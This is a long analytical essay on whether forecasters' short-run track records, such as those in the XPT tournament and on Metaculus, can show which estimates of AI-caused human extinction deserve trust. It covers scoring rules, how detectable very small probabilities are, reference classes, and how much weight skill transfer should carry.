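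The two groups tied across all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

On average, individual forecasters failed to beat the simple baselines of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing experts over superforecasters, or the reverse, would have. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline, and none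 that it beat the trend baseline.

### Accuracy and doom forecasts were unrelated

The institute then correlated each participant's near-term accuracy with their forecasts of several long-term risks. It also sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and looked at the median risk forecast in each. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to settle the doom question by asking the best forecasters, because selecting people by their scores on these 38 questions favors neither a high doom forecast nor a low one. A reader could still prefer the superforecasters for their older records in geopolitics, but the XPT scores add no support for that choice. Including the public doesn't reveal a pattern either. The institute surveyed several hundred members of the public, who forecast much less accurately than both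 tournament groups, and their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the medians of those two groups.

"Close to zero" still leaves room for a modest link. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Luck in the scores also hides part of any real relationship. If a share *r* of the variation in people's scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, the expected correlation between scores and doom forecasts is

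√*r* × (the correlation between skill and doom forecasts).

Suppose *r* is 0.25, which is quite possible given that there were 38 questions and many people answered only some of them. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as about 0.15, which the XPT could easily fail to detect.

Only a small part of the test was about AI, and most of the other questions are weak evidence of whether someone understands AI. Experts did better than superforecasters on the four AI outcomes in the table and also gave higher doom forecasts, so a score based on AI alone, unlike the total score, could show a positive link between accuracy and doom forecasts. But four outcomes, all driven by the same rapid improvement in AI models, are too few to establish one. More XPT questions resolve in 2030.

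### Why the result doesn't tell us whether skill transfers

The XPT can't show that short-run skill is useless for forecasting doom, because nobody knows whose doom forecasts are accurate. The institute measured whether more accurate short-run forecasters gave higher or lower probabilities of doom, not whether their doom forecasts were more accurate.

Suppose the most accurate short-run forecasters all put the risk of doom between 1% and 3%, while the least accurate give estimates from almost nothing to 50%, with half of them below 2%. Both groups could have a median of 2%, so comparing medians would show no link with accuracy. The more accurate forecasters might still be much better judges of doom, with the others making errors in both directions. The medians could also match if short-run skill didn't transfer and everyone was guessing. Telling these cases apart would require at least checking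 whether the more accurate forecasters' estimates of doom are less spread out, though even close agreement could come from a shared mistake.

Another explanation is that people with opposite views on doom hardly disagreed about the next few years. The institute compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and Karger said that their median forecasts on the near-term questions differed little. If two people make the same forecasts, no outcome can show which of them is more accurate. Karger compared the problem to telling a flat line from an exponential curve near its start, when the two look much the same. In 2024, before the institute had scored the questions, he told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected "a muddy picture", and that it would be wishful thinking to expect two years of results to show who was right.

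Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a less charitable explanation. They found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result is coming that could embarrass them. This could explain why months of discussion changed so few minds.

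However, the pattern could arise without bias. Someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it can outmanoeuvre people should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. A better reason to suspect bias is the finding that these participants also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. That could still reflect the common habit of assuming that others think as we do, and it isn't evidence about the size of the risk.

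### Do the AI misses discredit low doom forecasts?

The superforecasters gave an average probability below 10% to the AI progress that occurred, so they seem to have misunderstood AI, and a reader might give little weight to their 0.38% estimate of the chance of extinction. This argument has some force, since people who cite superforecasters against doom usually do so because of their accuracy. Two years before the scores came in, Hadshar warned that there was little evidence that this accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI.

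The table of AI outcomes gives a rough idea of how much the misses should count. If the four results were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would give the chance it assigned to all of them. The experts' figure is about 65 times the superforecasters'. But the results weren't independent. If we treat them as a single surprise and use the typical ratio between the groups' probabilities, the evidence favours the experts by only about three to one. Either way, it specifically favours their view of how fast AI was improving in the early 2020s.

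A doom forecast depends on much more than benchmark results. In the XPT teams' written explanations, the two main disputes were whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to kill everyone. Benchmark results bear on the first dispute. On the second, sceptics argued that the logistics would be extremely hard, that millions of people live in remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Other participants replied that AI could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, or could improve itself until it found another method. A model can win a mathematics medal without weakening the sceptics' arguments or establishing the replies.

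A survey after the tournament asked participants to forecast extinction assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. Their answers can be used to estimate how much the speed of progress mattered. The medians below come only from people who answered that survey, so the unconditional medians differ from those given earlier.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
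| AI-caused extinction by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

On these medians, a superforecaster convinced by the benchmark results that AGI was coming by 2070 should have raised the forecast for 2100 about fourfold, to 1%. That is still half of the experts' median without assuming AGI. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', compared with nine times without that assumption. Most of the disagreement therefore remains even if both groups expect AGI.

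The fourfold rise might be too large. The later questions didn't specify that AI had to cause human extinction, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1% in the main tournament. But if AGI arrived well before 2070, there would be more decades for something to go wrong by 2100. The superforecasters tripled their forecast when the deadline was extended to 2200, so very fast progress could reasonably raise their forecast for 2100 above 1%.

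A smaller project shows even more clearly that people can agree about AI progress and disagree about its danger. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The worried group, all experts, gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Yet Karger reported that the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in at least 95% of economically important fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The two groups may have interpreted that definition differently. Still, a sceptic who already expects AI that powerful won't start believing in doom just because the AI arrives earlier than expected.

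The misses also don't show that the experts' 3% is right. The experts were less wrong, but they still gave the olympiad result a chance of less than one in ten. Karger said that, even among experts, forecasts of how much companies would spend on their largest AI models had little to do with beliefs about risk. The experts' links to effective altruism could also explain why better AI forecasts and higher doom forecasts went together in the XPT. People in that movement tend to follow AI closely and to hear the arguments for doom, and following AI closely could improve their benchmark forecasts even if those arguments are wrong.

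Both groups' doom forecasts are also old. Participants stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, so the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast predates most of the progress that surprised them. They may have learned from their mistakes since then. In LEAP's recent surveys, superforecasters and experts gave almost identical medians on the Millennium Prize question and on METR's time horizons.

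The misses most weaken low forecasts that depend on harm coming late. The sceptics in the 22-person project gave a 30% chance to a broader set of AI disasters, including the death of half of humanity, within the next 1,000 years, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics' confidence about this century thus seems to come largely from expecting any disaster to take longer. People who have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve deserve less trust on that timing. But disasters also depend on how people use and regulate AI, and forecasts about use and regulation have missed in both directions.

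## Can a track record show whether very small probabilities are right?

The XPT's superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mainly about how small the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 is, with superforecasters putting it at 0.38% and AI experts at 3%. Forecasters can do very well on everyday questions without having to tell 0.38% from 3%, and it isn't obvious that their scores would suffer if they couldn't.

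### Two forecasters who differ only below 1%

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters who overstate very small probabilities would score almost as well as those who get them right. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true chance of every event they forecast, with those chances spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true chance. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even if the true chance is one in a million.

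F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G on the log score, and about a trillion on the Brier score. They conclude that a tendency to overestimate rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

To see where these numbers come from, write ε for G's floor, here 0.01, and *p* for the true chance of an event below the floor. On such an event, G's log score is worse than F's by an expected

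*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε)) ≈ ε − *p* + *p* ln(*p*/ε).

Averaged over *p* from 0 to ε, the expected gap on the log score is ε/4. On the Brier score the expected gap is (ε − *p*)², which averages ε²/3. Only a fraction ε of all events have probabilities below the floor, so the average gaps across the whole record are ε²/4 and ε³/3. With a floor of 1%, that is 0.000025 points per question on the log score and 0.0000003 on the Brier score.

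Luck has to be small enough for such a gap to show. If F and G forecast different events, and a single score has variance *v*, the difference between their averages over *N* events each has a standard error of √(2*v*/*N*). F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the gap is 1.645 standard errors, which means

*N* = 1.645² × 2*v* / gap².

The gap is proportional to ε² on the log score, so *N* grows with 1/ε⁴. On the Brier score, *N* grows with 1/ε⁶. Setting ε to 0.01 gives a hundred million for the log score and a trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor left out the constants and took the variance to be about 0.1 for both scores. The exact variances are 0.25 for the log score and 0.039 for the Brier score. With these and the constants included, the answers are about 2.2 billion and 1.9 trillion. So their calculation holds up, and if anything it understates how long a track record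 would need to be.

### What changes if they answer the same questions

However, nearly all of that noise arises because F and G forecast different events, and one of them may get more predictable ones. On forecasting platforms, people can answer the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on the 99% of questions where they give identical forecasts.

They differ only on events below the floor. If such an event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − *p*, which is less than 0.01. If it does happen, G gains ln(ε/*p*). The square of this difference averages ε/4 on the affected questions and ε²/4 on all questions, so the variance is about 0.000025, compared with 0.5 when the events were different. The log score now requires

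*N* = 1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 11/ε²,

or about 110,000 questions. If every question has a true chance below 1%, the gap and the variance are both ε/4, and the requirement falls to about 11/ε, or 1,100. The same steps work for the Brier score.

| What F and G forecast | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, all probabilities | 2.2 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| The same events, all probabilities | 110,000 | 81,000 |
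| The same events, all below 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

The Brier score performs terribly in the first row, but not when the forecasters answer the same questions. It then needs slightly fewer questions than the log score.

The figures in the bottom two rows are a little too low because the formula assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve. Among 1,100 events with an average chance of 0.5%, only five or six are expected to happen, and the results are lopsided. Without the bell-curve assumption, F has a 93% chance of winning on the log score with 1,100 questions and needs about 1,400 to reach 95%.

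Even 110,000 shared questions would be enough only if F and G were equally good at everything else, and real forecasters never are. F's lead on the log score is so small that errors of a quarter of a percentage point on all the other questions would erase it. A set containing only unlikely events avoids this problem because skill at judging other events, such as close elections, doesn't affect the result.

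Ordinary platforms contain few such questions. By early 2023, Metaculus had 1,463 resolved yes-or-no questions with a forecast made at least a month ahead. If the true chances were spread as in the thought experiment, about 15 of them would have been below 1%. An ordinary platform record therefore almost certainly couldn't expose G, although a purpose-built set of questions could.

### The simplest test

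Nobody needs to know the true chances to run a cruder test. Give a forecaster a list of unlikely events and wait. If the forecaster gives 1% to each of 299 independent events and none of them happens, the chance of that result under the forecasts was

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495,

or just under 5%. That is decent evidence that 1% was too high on average for those events. It doesn't show which of the forecasts were too high.

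The number of events needed is roughly three divided by the probability. To cast the same doubt on forecasts of 3%, 99 events in a row must fail to happen. For forecasts of 0.38% the number is 787, and for one in a million it is about three million. The test also catches only large errors reliably. If the forecasts say 1% and the true chance is 0.5%, there is only a 22% chance that all 299 events fail to happen.

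A track record can reveal much faster that forecasts are too low. Suppose someone gives each of 299 events a one in a million chance. If those forecasts are right, the chance that any of the events happens is about 0.03%, so a single occurrence would be strong evidence that the forecasts were too low.

The events have to be independent, so they would have to come from unrelated fields. A list of 299 AI disasters wouldn't work, nor would a list of 299 banks that might fail in the same financial crisis. The test is therefore a good way to check whether events that someone gives a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time, but it shows little about their knowledge of AI.

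### Has anyone run such a test?

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) wrote in *False Dichotomy Alert* that no one had tested whether superforecasters' methods help with extremely unlikely events. They were replying to the risk analyst Nassim Taleb, who had attacked forecasting tournaments as a way of judging extreme risks. They explained that IARPA had left very unlikely events out of its tournament because nobody learns much from questions almost everyone gets right. Their example of such a question was whether more than 100 million people would die in a nuclear war tomorrow.

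Tetlock, Lu and Mellers also expected the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. Their rough figures help explain why. A typical superforecaster who raises enough alarms to catch half of the events that happen also raises alarms for 16% of those that don't. If 30 of 100 possible events will happen, that means 15 correct alarms and about 11 false ones, which is useful. If one in 1,000 will happen, it means about 320 false alarms for each correct one.

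Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) replied in *The Probability Conflation* that the size of a disaster is even harder to estimate than its probability. If the chance of more than *x* deaths shrinks in proportion to 1/√*x*, for example, a tenfold error in the probability becomes a hundredfold error in the corresponding number of deaths. This is a serious objection to using tournaments to predict how bad a war might get. It matters less for doom questions, which fix the size of the disaster in advance, though forecasters still have to judge the probability.

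In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) proposed checking whether top forecasters' tiny probabilities contradict one another, and whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true chances. They also wanted to test giving people comparison values, such as the risk of being struck by lightning.

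Karger described an experiment of this kind in his 2024 interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Researchers can ask how likely a person is to die from lightning or a falling fridge and compare the answers with real statistics. He tried it on Rodriguez, who first guessed that fewer than one in a million Americans die from bee or wasp stings. When Karger told her that lightning kills about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. The statistics give about one in 50,000. A larger experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, had found that some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. It had only a few hundred participants so far, and Karger didn't know whether the result would last.

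These tests can show how to ask for small probabilities. They are less informative about doom forecasts, because there are records of lightning deaths but none of AI extinction. Karger answered that Rodriguez hadn't known the lightning figure either, so she faced similar uncertainty on both questions. That's true of her, but researchers can look up the answer only to the lightning question.

Researchers can also check tiny probabilities when they can repeat the event. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely an AI model is to give an unwanted response to each of a modest number of queries. It then extrapolates from the ten most dangerous queries to estimate the worst case among a million. These forecasts were often accurate, although they depended on which ten queries happened to be in the sample. Asteroid forecasts work similarly because astronomers have seen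 thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Doom forecasters have no record of smaller events of the same kind from which to extrapolate.

### Do people overstate rare events?

People's doom forecasts can depend heavily on how they are asked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of the public, the median forecast was a 2% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. When researchers showed the same respondents eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The median for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to one in 15 million.

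This looks like strong evidence that people say 2% when they mean "very unlikely". Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI extinction and put the chance at about 15%. But the second answers may be no better. When the institute removed the lowest probabilities from its list of examples, several respondents chose the lowest one left. Rodriguez's estimate for bee stings also moved towards the example she heard, though hers went up.

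Readers of the XPT's announcement disagreed about why the estimates dropped. The second version of the question used odds ("1 in 1,000") instead of percentages, and one commenter thought this alone could explain much of the drop. Another attributed it to the examples. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. The first commenter replied that even a thousandfold drop would matter a great deal. When Karger gave his interview, the institute hadn't repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters.

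There is a good reason not to accept the public's second answer, one in 30 million, at face value. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out that a calculated risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability also includes the chance that the argument is wrong, multiplied by the risk in that case. If someone's reasons for dismissing AI extinction have a 1% chance of being mistaken, and the risk would be 1% if they were, that adds one in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the public's answer. Both 1% figures are guesses, and no track record can confirm them either.

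Research on other subjects mostly suggests that people overestimate the probability of rare events when asked about them, and *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (Han and Budescu, 2022) reviews many such findings. One cause is that probabilities can't go below zero. Someone whose true estimate is 0.1% can easily answer ten percentage points too high but at most 0.1 points too low, so careless answers raise the average. The median is safer, but only if fewer than half of the people make the error. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the institute's 2023 post, suspected that people say 0.001% when they should say 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because 0.001% already seems low enough for the least likely things they can imagine.

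But forecasters can also be too confident that something won't happen. When forecasters in IARPA's tournament said they were certain, they were right only 84% of the time. Han and Budescu found something similar among professional forecasters surveyed by the European Central Bank. The typical forecasts of inflation and unemployment would have scored better if they had been less extreme, while the typical growth forecast needed almost no change.

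A common way to correct such errors is to raise the odds to a power. Unlike Dillon's straight-line correction, this can't produce a negative probability. Correcting for forecasters who are too timid with a power of 2 turns a 2% forecast into 0.04%, while correcting for forecasters who are too bold with a power of 0.7 turns it into about 6%. Anyone correcting a doom forecast would first have to know which error the forecaster makes at very low probabilities, and data from mid-range forecasts can't show that.

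Breaking a question into parts doesn't reliably help. People sometimes give an outcome's separate causes a higher total probability than the outcome itself, so adding up the causes can raise a doom forecast. But seeing the small probability of each path to an outcome can also make people judge the outcome less likely, which is called the "unlikelihood effect". Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers caused much of the effect.

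Small probabilities can still contain information. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist who studied the value of precise forecasts, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precise numbers improved accuracy especially on very rare events such as mass atrocities. So forecasters shouldn't round everything unlikely to 5%. But his results come from questions that researchers could score, and they don't show that anyone can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

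### Does the log score push forecasts up?

The log score can heavily penalize forecasters who underestimate the chance of a disaster. Suppose the true chance is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. Each time the event fails to happen, the second forecaster scores 0.009 better. When it does happen, the second forecaster scores 2.3 worse, which cancels the gains from about 250 questions where it didn't. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommended the log score for this reason, because a forecaster who wrongly says 0% can still recover under the Brier score but not under the log score.

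Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this makes it rational for uncertain forecasters to report the higher end of their range. That's wrong as a general rule, and their own footnote gives the right answer, which is the mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance of doom is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. If *m* is the mean of these values, the expected log score for reporting *r* is

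−*m* ln(*r*) − (1 − *m*) ln(1 − *r*),

so only the mean matters, and the best report is *r* = *m*. Here that is 2.2%, while the middle value is 0.1%. The Brier score gives the same answer.

If the forecaster's five possibilities are equally likely, 2.2% is the chance that the event will happen, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration. But a reader could easily take it to mean that the forecaster thinks the risk is around 2%, when the forecaster thinks it is probably 0.1% or less but might be 10%.

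The log score also penalizes overestimates. If the true chance is 0.1%, saying 1% adds an average penalty of 0.0067 per question, almost five times the 0.0014 for saying 0.01%. The overestimate feels safer only because its penalty builds up in tiny amounts, while the penalty for the underestimate comes all at once, as it would have for Tetlock's specialists if there had been a nuclear war.

Forecasters who want to avoid that one disastrous score may set a floor, as G does. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of tournaments for AI forecasting bots, found that capping extreme predictions was the habit that best separated the stronger winners from the weaker ones in autumn 2025 (correlation 0.48). On ordinary questions, a floor barely worsens a bot's score and limits the damage from its mistakes. A good record can therefore come partly from a habit that would make the same bot's estimates of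 very rare disasters far too high.

Contests can also push forecasts down. If ten events each have a 1% chance, there is a 90% chance that none of them happens, in which case whoever gave the lowest probabilities wins. Someone who cares only about winning should therefore forecast less than 1%. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) makes a similar complaint, that current scores don't penalize forecasters enough for ignoring extreme risks. This complaint and Narayanan and Kapoor's can both be right, though they seem opposed, because errors about rare events in either direction barely change a score dominated by ordinary questions.

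Neither pressure can explain much about the XPT's doom forecasts, since no payment depended on whether they came true. Some researchers would prefer to push forecasts upwards deliberately, using scores that punish underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates, because underestimates are more dangerous. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock rejected this, arguing that if policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should teach them why smaller risks matter instead of inflating the forecasts.

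## How much should a good short-run record change trust in a doom forecast?

Many doom forecasts are well above 1%, so the difficulty of checking tiny probabilities doesn't settle how much to trust them. Suppose one group puts doom at 2% and another at 20%, and one of them has a much better record on questions about AI a year ahead. Should a reader move towards that group's doom forecast, and if so, how far?

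### The reference-class objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a good short-run record shouldn't change the reader's trust in a doom forecast at all. They start with how people normally estimate probabilities. An insurer, for example, looks at past accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class. Different reasonable choices of class might change the estimate by about 20%, which is good enough for insurance. Choosing a reference class is harder in geopolitics. No country had ever left the euro when Greece looked likely to in 2015, but Tetlock suggested treating a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

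People have proposed estimating the risk of human extinction from AI by comparison with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from these cases whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about.

The lack of similar cases also makes the forecasters hard to judge. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced, without giving evidence, that aliens would land within a year, Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't take a landing any more seriously, because they don't expect skill at elections to carry over to aliens. They think AI doom is also too different from anything in a forecaster's record.

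People's indifference in the alien example doesn't show that none of the skill transferred, because a landing seems so unlikely that even strong evidence would leave it unlikely. If a reader started at one in a billion and counted the announcement as hundred-to-one evidence for a landing, the chance would rise to only about one in ten million, which most people would still ignore. Few people start with a probability anywhere near that low for AI doom.

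Narayanan and Kapoor argue more convincingly that skilled forecasters have little advantage when there is hardly any evidence to weigh. They looked at the explanations XPT participants wrote and found much the same speculation that anyone might offer, such as that AI might talk the operators of critical systems into giving up control, or that it might look for resources in space and leave us alone.

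Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of predicting AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, is evidence about a forecaster's predictions of later milestones. But they think precisely defined milestones are often too narrow to matter. When they wrote in 2024, more than 1,300 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with this forecast but thought it meant little, because the question only required machines to do well on graduate exams.

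They aren't entirely consistent about whether accuracy on some questions carries over to others. They say that anyone who does trust the XPT's doom forecasts should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters have beaten subject experts in past research. That research was about other questions, so this argument assumes that accuracy carries over, and it favours the lower forecast. If a record on other questions can't support a forecast of 20%, it can't support the superforecasters' 0.38% either. The paper also discusses only the reasons why doom forecasts might be too high, since people use high forecasts to justify restrictions on AI. It may be fair to expect people who want restrictions to justify them, but that doesn't make low forecasts more accurate.

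### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, then at Metaculus and previously at the Forecasting Research Institute, replied to the essay soon afterwards in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that someone who keeps being surprised by AI progress probably has a poor model of what drives it, so we should be less inclined to believe their claim that AI is all hype. If Metaculus users are right about the pace of AI more often than others, they probably understand its causes fairly well.

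People base their benchmark forecasts and, at least in part, their doom forecasts on the same model of AI, so evidence about that model bears on both. This is a more specific reason to expect transfer than a general talent for forecasting. But a short-run record tests some beliefs much better than others. "AI is all hype" is a claim about what AI will be able to do, so a record on AI progress tests it directly. Someone could also expect very fast progress and think that people will easily keep control of the resulting systems, and being right about the progress wouldn't test the belief about control.

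The argument also depends on which forecasters have been right. The Metaculus crowd's scores on AI questions have only modestly beaten easy baselines. Hickman's rule would lower trust in everyone who underestimated AI, including the XPT's superforecasters and, to a lesser degree, its experts.

Hickman points out that we also lack good reference classes for nuclear war. James Acton, writing for Metaculus, compared forecasting nuclear use to forecasting an American election using only the results from before 1804. He still thought forecasting was worth trying, partly because it makes people ask what would raise or lower the danger.

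Hickman cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example of a crowd forecasting well. Metaculus users gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January. On 11 February 2022, two days after Al Jazeera published an article saying Russia would not invade, the forecast jumped to 70%. The invasion began on 24 February. The crowd interpreted conflicting reports well, but it had those reports and many earlier invasions to draw on, and it learned the outcome within about ten weeks. The example is good evidence that forecasters can handle some events that commentators find unthinkable, but doom by 2100 is a much harder case.

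### Are the long-range numbers forecasts at all?

Even skilled forecasters might not be using much of their skill when they estimate the probability of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the XPT's figures mostly reflect how much each group worries about AI, which would make the figures closer to opinion poll results than to forecasts.

The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, explains how careful people could reach very different estimates of existential risk. One reason is that the answers have no natural limits. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it's between ten thousand and a few billion, which limits the possible error. But the chance of a disaster could be one in ten or one in ten billion, and nothing obvious rules out either.

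Data often help less than one might hope. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that the frequency of attacks falls very regularly as the death toll rises. titotal extended this trend to an attack that kills everyone, got a chance of three in a billion over the next 50 years, and advised readers not to take the number very seriously. The trend holds across a thousandfold range of death tolls, and the extrapolation extends it another ten millionfold. If the trend curved downwards very slightly, the estimate could be a thousand times lower. Forecasters have far fewer AI-caused deaths to extrapolate from, and today's systems may be a poor guide to the ones people worry about.

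People's reluctance to give very low probabilities adds to the error. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes might give a 5% chance that Yellowstone will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years, because 1% sounds overconfident. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high.

Breaking a forecast into steps can cause the opposite error. Nate Silver made this error in 2015 despite his strong record of forecasting elections. He gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, because he assumed that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5⁶ is about 1.6%). But a candidate who survives the early stages is probably stronger than he first seemed, so his chances should improve at the later ones. Trump's win doesn't by itself show that the forecast was unsound, since 2% events sometimes happen, but Silver later accepted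 that his reasoning was wrong.

These are good reasons to expect large errors in doom forecasts, but some people may still do better than others. A forecaster who has made a habit of resisting the urge to say 5% about everything unfamiliar can apply that habit to new subjects. But ordinary track records contain few questions that would show whether a forecaster has it.

titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, adds a problem that affects whichever risk looks worst. Suppose a researcher estimates the chance of extinction from each of 100 threats and picks the highest. Threats that the researcher overestimated tend to rise to the top, so the winner is probably there partly by mistake. Statisticians call this the *optimizer's curse*. In titotal's simulation, about two-thirds of the estimates were within a factor of 100 of the truth, and the top threat's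 estimate was typically about 60,000 times too high.

That number depends heavily on how likely the simulation assumes the threats to be. Nine out of ten have a true chance below one in a million. If AI is a typical member of such a list, its true risk is almost certainly tiny, whatever anyone has learned about AI. titotal admits that the assumption is shaky, since it comes from patterns in the sizes of earthquakes, wars and similar events, and calls the result highly uncertain. The curse is still real, and people who focus on AI because it came top of a ranking should expect its risk to be somewhat overestimated. The effect would be weaker for estimators with smaller errors, but no existing record shows how large anyone's errors are on questions like these.

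### When a good forecaster disagrees with you

Some people who take forecasting records very seriously still don't defer to them on strange long-range questions. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, summer 2026), Scott Alexander writes that it would be foolish to doubt good forecasters, human or AI, on the kinds of questions that have tested them, such as next year's elections and wars. He is less sure about long-term, society-wide and very unusual events.

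He then asked two AI forecasting systems for the chance of a US–China treaty that slows AI and uses cryptography to check what data centres are doing. They gave 1% and 2.2%. His movement was putting much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at. He admitted that this looked bad, since he had rejected the forecasters the first time they seriously challenged his views. He might still be right about the treaty, but anyone can dismiss an unwelcome forecast this way. His reasoning would be more convincing if he had decided which questions the systems could handle before he saw their answers.

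The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. A group of superforecasters reviewed his report and gave 1%. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) explains that he moved only a little towards their estimate because their written arguments mostly hadn't persuaded him and he was unsure how much to defer to their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven.

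He did accept that if a higher forecast from the superforecasters would have raised his own, a lower one has to reduce it at least somewhat. The reduction can be small if he expected their forecast to be lower, as he thinks he did. It can be zero only if he would also have ignored a forecast that matched or exceeded his.

### Calculating what a record is worth

We can work out how much the possibility of transfer matters. Take the two groups that give doom 2% and 20%, and suppose a reader starts out trusting them equally. The reader's own forecast is then the average, 11%. Now the groups' near-term AI questions resolve, and the results favour the first group by 9 to 1. If skill on those questions certainly transfers to doom, the first group gets 90% of the weight and the forecast becomes

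0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

If skill certainly doesn't transfer, the forecast stays at 11%. If the chance of transfer is *t*, the forecast is

*t* × 3.8% + (1 − *t*) × 11%.

The table also shows what happens if the same record belongs to the group that gives 20%.

| Chance that skill transfers | Forecast if the record favours the 2% group | Forecast if the record favours the 20% group |
|---|---|---|
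| 0% | 11% | 11% |
| 10% | 10.3% | 11.7% |
| 50% | 7.4% | 14.6% |
| 100% | 3.8% | 18.2% |

Someone who thinks transfer is unlikely but possible should therefore move a little, by less than one percentage point in this example. Narayanan and Kapoor's position that a record is no evidence holds only if *t* is exactly zero, which is hard to be sure of, while Hickman's position can hold even if *t* is far below 100%.

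The calculation assumes that one of the two groups' numbers is right, although both could be far too high or too low. The "9 to 1" figure assumes that the results were nine times as likely if the first group has the better model of AI than if the second does. That is strong evidence to get from a few dozen questions that all depend on the same trends. The reader also has to choose *t* without any data on it, and the record doesn't change that choice.

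The assumption that skill transfers either fully or not at all matters less. If skill transfers partly, one could instead weaken the evidence, for example by taking the square root of the 9 to 1 ratio, which gives 3 to 1. The forecast is then 6.5%, close to the 7.4% from assuming a 50% chance of full transfer.

The method of averaging matters more. Many forecasting researchers prefer to average odds geometrically, which gives low forecasts more weight. For forecasts of 2% and 20%, this gives 6.7% before anyone looks at a record. Switching to this method lowers the combined forecast about as much as a 9 to 1 record with a 60% chance of transfer.

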